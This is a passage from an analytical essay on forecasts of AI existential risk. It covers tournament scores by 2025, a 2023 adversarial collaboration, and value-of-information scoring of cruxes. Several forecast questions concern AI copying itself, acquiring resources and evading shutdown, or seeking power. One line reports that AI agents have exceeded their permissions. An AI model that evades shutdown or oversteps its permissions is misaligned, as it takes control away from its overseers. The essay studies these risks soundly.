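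Economic growth looked like an exception. Superforecasters put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100 at about 3%, while AI experts put it at 25%. Karger called this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions and thought it might explain much of the difference over risk. But the 25% was the median of only five AI experts, according to Hadshar's figures. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters. The survey had no rewards or discussion, so it is not obviously the better measure. Still, the median of five forecasts is one person's answer, which is weak evidence for a theory about why the two groups disagree.

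### What happened by mid-2025

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarizes the scores. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The four AI questions concerned language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages), and the olympiad gold medal. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

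| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters' figure for the olympiad is about a seventh of Yudkowsky's 16%. The experts' figure is close to Christiano's 8%, though he gave an AI takeover a much higher probability than they gave extinction from AI.

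The experts clearly did better on these four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' account of AI progress by a factor of about 65, or six bits. If they count as a single question with the average ratio, the gain is 1.3 bits. The right figure is somewhere in between, because all four questions depend on the same progress in language models. Even the lower figure is more than Yudkowsky gained over Christiano.

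Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the bottom 3% of participants.

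Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat assuming no change but not extending the trend.

The institute explains that many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to distinguish forecasters. If one person gives each unlikely event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, about 17 of them would have to fail to happen before the results favored the first person by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. When extending a straight line is the best strategy, everyone who does so benefits, and Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he and Christiano would both do so.

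The institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other threats. A year earlier, Karger had guessed that experts might forecast AI more accurately but that the overall results would be unclear. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years would show who was right about the larger questions.

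A correlation near zero does not prove that there is no connection. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and a good forecast of the price of hydrogen says little about anyone's understanding of machine learning. Most people also answered only some of the questions, so luck must have had a large effect on their scores. If other errors are small,

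observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in short-run accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views about risk would appear as 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people. The result therefore rules out a strong link between general short-run accuracy and views about risk, in either direction, but not a weak link or one that exists only between skill at forecasting AI and views about AI.

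### Right about progress, unproven about risk

Someone worried about AI might still feel entitled to some credit, because the experts gave higher estimates of the danger than the other forecasters and were less surprised by AI, though it surprised both groups.

Experts expected fast progress in other fields too, which is one reason for caution in interpreting their AI forecasts. In 2022 the median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. These were climate experts, not AI experts, but they too expected faster progress than superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology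 they study, which would have made them less wrong about AI, where progress was fast, and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Two fields are not enough to establish this, but we can't tell from the AI results alone whether experts had special insight or a general expectation of rapid change.

More important, both groups think powerful AI will probably exist by 2100, so disagreement about whether it will arrive doesn't explain most of the gap in their risk estimates. Participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made many people take the danger seriously, would affirm by various dates that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. For 2100, the median was 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts. The experts' estimate of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. If both groups thought AGI equally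 dangerous once it arrived, the experts' estimate should have been only about 1.2 times as high, or somewhat more if an earlier arrival leaves more time for disaster.

Most of the disagreement must therefore concern what happens after such systems exist. The organizers' summary of the arguments supports this. The less worried participants expected progress to slow, but they were also more confident that researchers would solve the alignment problem, that governments would regulate, and that people would decline to use systems that seemed dangerous. A high score on MATH in 2025 tests the belief that progress will slow but has little bearing on the others. A superforecaster could admit being wrong on all four AI questions, expect AGI twenty years sooner, and still believe without contradiction that people would manage it safely.

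The surprisingly fast progress should raise estimates of AI risk somewhat, because it leaves less time for the laws and safety research that the superforecasters were relying on. But none of the resolved AI questions measured how quickly governments and researchers would react.

### Questions for 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the one on AGI looks most likely to separate the groups. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits, but if he does not, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 0.12 bits.

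The 9% comes from only five people, so it has the same weakness as the growth forecast. The median among all the experts who answered, including those on other subjects, was 3%, in which case a "yes" would provide 1.6 bits of evidence. The question also depends on one man's use of a disputed word. For 2050, the superforecasters gave 21% and the AI experts 46%, so even a "no" would provide about half a bit.

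The question about the date of advanced AI has more precise conditions. The median superforecaster gave a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120, and the median AI expert gave one of 2029 to 2100. Advanced AI before 2030 would therefore surprise the experts considerably and the superforecasters even more. Such an early arrival no longer looks far-fetched. By late 2026 the best models were well past the programming and question-answering conditions, though a two-hour examination by hostile judges is a different kind of test.

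Other questions due in 2030 concern the economy, including the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, American spending on computer research, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Unlike test scores, these measure whether AI is changing how people live. Some of the remaining questions can't separate the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

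With eight years of results, the institute can also check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. That would be a better test than the 2025 one, because trends have more time to break and a "no change" forecast should be harder to match.

Even if the experts proved clearly right about AGI, the two groups would probably still disagree widely about risk. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI in the tournament itself. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Based on these answers, AGI would worry both groups more and widen the gap between them in percentage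 points, though an arrival by 2030 might alarm both groups even more.

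## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

Readers of the tournament's results suggested that so few people had changed their minds because the participants had argued about AI alongside many other questions. Some also doubted that the experts included anyone who could make the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, a single subject and moderated calls. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to see whether a better debate would bring the two sides together. They also wanted the participants to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk.

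### Who took part

The 11 skeptics had taken part in the tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The researchers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and cooperated with their teammates. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people likely to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. Several of those they found had strong public forecasting records.

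Some participants did not fit these thresholds. Two skeptics started the study at 1.5% and 3%, perhaps because an existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Three members of the concerned group started at 10%, 9% and 4%.

The researchers picked people who disagreed, and few participants held middling views, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts or superforecasters are in general. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. A difference between the groups could therefore come from their beliefs about AI or from their forecasting habits.

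The way participants were selected made the study a fairer test of persuasion than the tournament. If good communicators with time to talk could not change each other's minds, a lack of contact between the two sides is a less likely explanation for the dispute.

### Eight weeks of argument

As extra preparation, the skeptics read a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The researchers asked everyone to spend 3 to 10 hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' reading accounts for some of the difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study therefore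 tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern would persuade skeptics than whether skeptical arguments would persuade the concerned group.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in a few times when discussions became combative.

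The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four other questions, three of which resolve by 2030 and one by 2070.

The researchers also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% cannot also give a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 50%, because those two numbers alone imply an overall risk of at least 5%. The researchers asked people to correct such answers, and dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts (2%) as impossible or highly implausible. So the participants mostly understood the exercise. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and there is little evidence on how accurate such conditional forecasts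 are.

### Why the estimates moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics at the start | Skeptics at the end | Concerned group at the start | Concerned group at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians, measured in log odds, fell from 8.4 bits to 7.7. Even this modest convergence owed little to the debate. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and nobody in that group raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, citing better prospects for coordination and for slowing down research.

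Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people do not immediately die out. This participant now gave such a takeover a 10% chance, so most of the drop moved probability from one kind of disaster to another. A different participant cited a second look at what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, having found the record less bleak than expected. The last of the six gave no reason.

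Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing mistake and one made no change. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% out of concern about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. Another raised an estimate after realizing that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count, then lowered it after working out that the economy could shrink as much as the definition required only if about 85% of humanity died.

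One skeptic found a flaw in their own forecast without learning anything new about AI. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. A forecaster who expects future evidence to raise an estimate should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied the estimate by ten. A second tenfold increase, which the skeptic said had "very little in the way of logic" behind it, still brought the estimate to only one in a million.

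Political events that anyone could observe led to a fall from 60% to 30% in the concerned group within two months, a change of 1.8 bits. Yet when the researchers asked about particular policies, members of the group often expected them to make little difference to their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these answers seem inconsistent with what several people then did. A general change of mood in government may matter more than any single rule, but the inconsistency also supports the suspicion, raised by Kahneman's experience with Treisman, that people are poor at predicting what will change their minds.

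Participants in adversarial collaborations normally change their beliefs only slightly, even when they have run experiments. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider." Nobody said the results had favored their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

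These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Isch and colleagues heard only from people whose projects had ended in a publication or were close to one. Those scholars also had new data to react to. The AI study's participants had only each other's arguments and the news, so it isn't surprising that the news had more effect than the arguments.

### Stating the other side's case

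At the end of the study, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's summary of them. The summaries mostly matched the originals, for both the high-risk and low-risk cases.

The concerned group's summary left out two of the skeptics' main arguments, although a few individuals touched on them. One was that we have little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and the other was that 2100 is too soon. Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the long-term disagreement comes from these same two subjects, the goals AI systems will have and how long they will take to become far more capable than people.

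The skeptics' summary left out the argument that human survival would also require many things to go right. One concerned participant said the two sides differ in whether they assume success or failure by default. A skeptic lists the steps that must all occur for humanity to die out. With five steps, each 50% likely given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 3%. A concerned participant lists the steps that must all occur for humanity to survive, and the same calculation puts the probability of survival at about 3%. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what happens if humanity does nothing in particular to save itself.

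The skeptics also attributed to the other side an argument that its members used much less, that people should be very cautious about extremely bad outcomes even when they are unlikely. A skeptic can accept this argument completely without moving any closer to 20%, because it is a reason to act on a small probability rather than to raise the estimate.

Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants said the same of the skeptics. Four people, three of them in the concerned group, were dissatisfied. Some thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. That seems right, although understanding why people find their arguments convincing is harder than listing those arguments.

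### Different forecasts for 2030

In the tournament, people who were worried about AI and people who were not made much the same short-run forecasts, but in this study their forecasts often differed. The concerned group's median was higher on 27 of the 33 quick questions, lower on three and equal on three. The table shows a selection of the ten-minute forecasts, plus two marked "in depth".

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
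|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (in depth) | 25% | 1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| The US implements at least 4 of a list of 12 AI policies | 65% | 15% |
| The US implements at least 5 of the same 12 policies (in depth) | 36% | 50% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI of their own because it sought power | 30% | 5% |
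| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| China and Taiwan fight an armed conflict | 30% | 25% |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
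| One of the top four AI laboratories is in a country that is not a democracy | 10% | 20% |

The way the questions were chosen partly explains the contrast with the tournament. The researchers wrote the tournament questions themselves, but in the collaboration, people who disagreed about AI spent two months looking for questions that mattered to their dispute, and the researchers kept the most promising ones. Questions chosen this way were likely to produce more disagreement than forecasts of test scores.

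The concerned group expected more danger than the skeptics, but they also gave higher probabilities to several events that would be reassuring or would slow AI down. They gave a 12% chance that yearly corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, compared with the skeptics' 5%. They gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own risk estimates, compared with the skeptics' 3%. The concerned group seems to have expected more upheaval of every kind, whereas many skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

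Comparing the two groups' records in 2030 will be complicated. Most unusual events on a long list do not happen by a given date, so the skeptics may well score better simply because they gave most of the events low probabilities. They would deserve credit for good short-run forecasting, but their score would not show whether slow change is also a safe assumption for the rest of the century.

The two questions about American policy show why it is risky to rely on any single row of the table. Both concerned the same list of 12 proposals. When participants had ten minutes to consider whether the government would be implementing at least four of them, the concerned group's forecast was 50 points higher than the skeptics'. When they had an hour to consider whether it would formally implement at least five, the skeptics' forecast was 14 points higher. Any government that implements five has also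 implemented four, so the skeptics' forecasts of 15% for at least four and 50% for at least five cannot both be good, even allowing for the small change of wording. Most of the other differences in the table also come from forecasts made in ten minutes.

Opinion also varied widely within each group. On the question about evaluators and autonomous AI, forecasts ran from 3% to 60% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 25% among the skeptics. One of the most worried participants gave only 6%, because they doubted anyone would think it a good idea to test such abilities in an open enough environment. Some of the skeptics who gave higher figures thought safety organizations would have an incentive to announce that a model had passed. Forecasts on this question therefore did not always reflect how worried a participant was about AI.

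The two groups disagreed most clearly on a longer-term question: whether, by 2070, world output would exceed its previous peak by at least 15% in a single year. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 43%, and the skeptics gave it 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%. But the 22 participants were split over whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely, so it would not clearly support either side's view of the danger.

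### The questions in December 2026

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, but the mathematical one appears to have an answer. It required an AI system to be "responsible for the solution" to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI counted as responsible if a panel from Open Philanthropy judged that prompts to it had identified the "key pieces of a solution". The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof found with AI in November 2026 should qualify.

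The skeptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group had, so the result favors their forecast by one bit. In the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, the same proof favored Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, by up to one bit. The proof can hardly be evidence for both optimism and pessimism. It shows who had better expectations about AI and mathematics, which neither group thought had much to do with catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not, while the skeptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not.

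The coding question is whether an AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. By late 2026, AI agents supervised by engineers were rewriting programs many times longer than that, so the argument would now be over "reliably" and "bug-free" rather than length. Human programmers seldom meet that standard either. The groups' forecasts were only five points apart, so the answer will provide little evidence about which group is right.

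AI has also come close to meeting the standard in the forecasting question, which compares an AI with the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly level with human professionals, but the test won't take place until 2030. If the AI wins, the result will favor the concerned group by a ratio of 1.7. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, gave an AI win only a 19% chance.

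The regulation question was whether there would be a federal rule "requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Congress is considering bills to regulate the most advanced models but has not passed one. If there is still no such rule when the question closes, the result will favor the skeptics by 4.5 to 1, or 2.2 bits. The wording does not specify which systems the rule must cover or how demanding the tests must be, so people could dispute whether a narrow rule counts. There is also no enforced international agreement to pause AI research for six months, which both groups had thought unlikely.

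Economic growth has also been closer to what the skeptics expected. The American economy grew by less than 3% in both 2024 and 2025, so it would have to grow by an average of more than 4.4% a year from 2026 to 2030 to reach the question's average of 4% a year by 2030.

Developers have reported cases of AI agents exceeding their permissions, but the question about autonomous capabilities requires evaluators to conclude that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

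### A thousand years

The groups were closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey about the long-term effects of AI. It covered six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction, which people might cause on purpose with AI, AI might cause on purpose, or AI might cause by accident. In the fourth, the population would fall below half its 2023 level. In the other two, the typical country would rate its life below 4 out of 10, either because people misused AI or because AI did harm without human direction. (The typical country's rating at the time was about 5.7.)

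| When one of the six outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of at least one bad outcome at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%. The two groups' totals are close, but they disagree about when the danger comes. The skeptics think a disaster after 2100 is much more likely than the concerned group does. The concerned group mostly expects people either to lose control this century or to come through safely, while the skeptics expect a lower risk that continues for many generations.

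Broadening the definition of disaster narrows the gap more than allowing for a few survivors does. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, still a very large difference. The survey shows which outcomes divided them:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
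|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| The population falls by more than half without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI is in use and the typical life rating is above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and the typical life rating is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
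| Powerful AI is in use and people's misuse of it pushes the rating below 4 | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned group considered an excellent outcome nearly three times as likely as the skeptics did. Its members expected AI to make life either much better or much worse, while the skeptics gave more weight to futures in which life goes on much as before. The skeptics considered deliberate human misuse the most likely of the three routes to extinction, and the concerned group considered it the least likely.

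Participants also gave the year by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this condition, AI would need at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, so these dates are not forecasts of a catastrophe.

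The skeptics' date seems hard to reconcile with the 90% chance they gave that AI will surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. To find out why they expected such a long delay, the researchers read the skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them. Some skeptics thought a few important tasks would still need people, as has happened with driving. Others expected AI's physical skills to lag far behind its mental ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive.

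Two of the skeptics expected limited gains from training AI on text, but said they would revise their expectations of AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data the way people do. None of the study's 37 forecasting questions covered this kind of learning.

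## How much any one question would narrow the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each of the study's 37 questions in two ways to find out which mattered most. A question's value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate of the risk. Its value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. On both scores, even the best questions for 2030 would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

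### What one person expects to learn

Suppose someone's estimate of the risk is p. They think there is a probability c that the answer to some question will be yes. Their estimate will become y if it is yes and n if it is no. Then

VOI = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster whose estimate has moved from p to y expects to score D(y, p) higher by reporting y than by reporting p. VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers, which information theorists call mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero only if neither answer would change the estimate. The study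 used base-10 logarithms.

In the study's own example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. For Alice,

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

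The most she could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen. Knowing that would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question is worth 2.08% of the maximum. By the study's standards it is a good one, about as informative as the concerned group's best question.

At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, describes a skeptic, Eve, who put the risk at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a pair of events involving AI-driven cyberattacks and a deadly security breach, and said her estimate would still be 3% if they happened. The question therefore has zero value of information (VOI) for her, even if other people would find the events alarming.

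Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. But the raw score, D, is smaller for the first move (about 0.0002) than for the second (0.0015). The order reverses, to 4.9% and 0.8%, when each score is divided by the most a person at that starting probability can expect to learn. That maximum is only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer, and about seventy times larger for someone at 25%. The percentages are therefore the fairer way to compare the groups.

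If each participant could learn the answer to the question most informative to them, the median participant would gain 5.3% of the maximum possible gain in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the highest of several dozen rough estimates tends to be an overestimate by chance.

### Why a skeptic cannot expect to be persuaded

The scores are low partly for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. Like Alice's, any coherent estimate must equal the weighted average of the estimates that might replace it. Suppose a skeptic is at 0.1% and thinks there is a probability q of learning something that will raise the estimate to 1% or more. The estimate cannot fall below zero in the remaining cases, so

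0.1% ≥ q × 1% + (1 − q) × 0%

and q can be at most 10%. Even that is possible only if every other outcome would convince the skeptic that there is no risk at all. In general, nobody can coherently give more than a 1 in k chance that their estimate will rise at least k-fold. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%.

This limit applies to everything the skeptic might learn, so asking more or better questions would not remove it. The limit is much looser for someone who starts at 25%. That person could coherently expect a 76% chance of their estimate falling to 1%, provided that the other 24% of outcomes would make them certain of catastrophe. So if the two groups expect to end up closer together, this will usually be because the concerned group expects good news.

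The limit applies only to what people can expect, so a skeptic who sees a 0.5% chance of becoming seriously worried may still end up that worried. A low VOI doesn't make a skeptic closed-minded either, since anyone who is confident of something, rightly or wrongly, must also expect to stay confident.

### Scoring a disagreement

To calculate VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure of how much two people disagree. They asked how much each would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's estimate, if the other were right, and added the two gains. The sum is a symmetric distance that Kullback defined in 1959, as *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains. For estimates a and b it simplifies to

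disagreement = (a − b) × (logit a − logit b)

where logit a is the logarithm of the odds, a ÷ (1 − a). The formula multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log odds.

VOD is the two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. They usually assign different probabilities to a yes, so the researchers calculated the expected disagreement using the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is called a convergent crux, because learning the answer should bring the two people closer together. One with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, and its answer should push them further apart.

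In principle, a single question could resolve nearly all of a disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic boom by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but they put the chance of a boom at 1% and 44% respectively. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely, so the VOD is 99.3% of the maximum. The limit on small estimates doesn't prevent this, because the first person doesn't expect the boom. A question scores this well only when two people agree on how high the risk would be with or without an event but disagree about whether the event will happen. The participants in the study seldom agreed that closely on those risks.

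### The best convergent crux

The question with the highest VOD was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was expected to narrow the pair's disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030. No other question came first in more than seven pairings.

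The pair with the median score was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases). Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael gave 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22.2%.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
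| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move, while a no would bring them closer because Yael would become less worried. Weighted by the combined probability, the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than now.

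Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the gap of 22.7 percentage points, which reduces it to 21.48. But the 5.35% is a fall in the product of two gaps, and the gap in percentage points does not shrink in the same proportion. Weighting 30.3 and 19.2 points directly gives about 21.66, a fall of 4.6%. By either calculation, the best question available would close the gap by about one point.

Even that one point depends on whose forecast of the evaluators we use. Yael's possible estimates must average 22.9%, by Yael's own probabilities, and Blake barely moves, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely and should expect it to fall to 20.9. The reported convergence comes from averaging these two expectations. If we treat Blake's estimate as fixed,

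expected change in the gap = (combined chance of yes − Yael's chance of yes) × (Yael's estimate if yes − Yael's estimate if no)

or (22.2% − 31.5%) × 11.1 points, which is a fall of about one point. So the question is convergent because Blake finds the alarming answer less likely than Yael does. If they had agreed about its probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed.

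Blake's estimate would change unusually little for a skeptic's. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold after a yes. A yes would worry some concerned participants more because it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, but it would worry others less, so the question was divergent for a few pairs.

### How the other questions ranked

The table shows some of the other scores as percentages of their maximum. Each percentage is a separate median, so a row does not describe any single pair of people.

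| Event, by 2030 unless stated | VOI for the concerned | VOI for the skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 0.46% | 0.00% | 2.81% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Unasked, AI writes and deploys software better at writing AI | 0.40% | 0.03% | 1.58% |
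| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by 15% in one year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |
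| The US implements at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. Since VOI cannot be negative, for each one at least half of each group would not have changed their estimates. One of the six was American economic growth above 4%, which people often discuss as an early sign of transformative AI. Several participants pointed out that the American economy had grown that fast before, for instance in the late 1990s. The others were mandatory testing of AI systems, a partisan split over AI, AI successfully writing academic reviews and popular apps, and two questions about instrumental convergence.

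The scores of zero for instrumental convergence are odd, because both groups thought the idea important. One question asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems pursuing convergent instrumental goals. A concerned participant said these would not be hard to produce, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. A low score can therefore mean that researchers worded the question badly, not that its subject is irrelevant.

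The question about long-run economic growth was the most informative one for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what high growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought a year of 15% growth would raise the risk, eight that it would lower the risk, and four that it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

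### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

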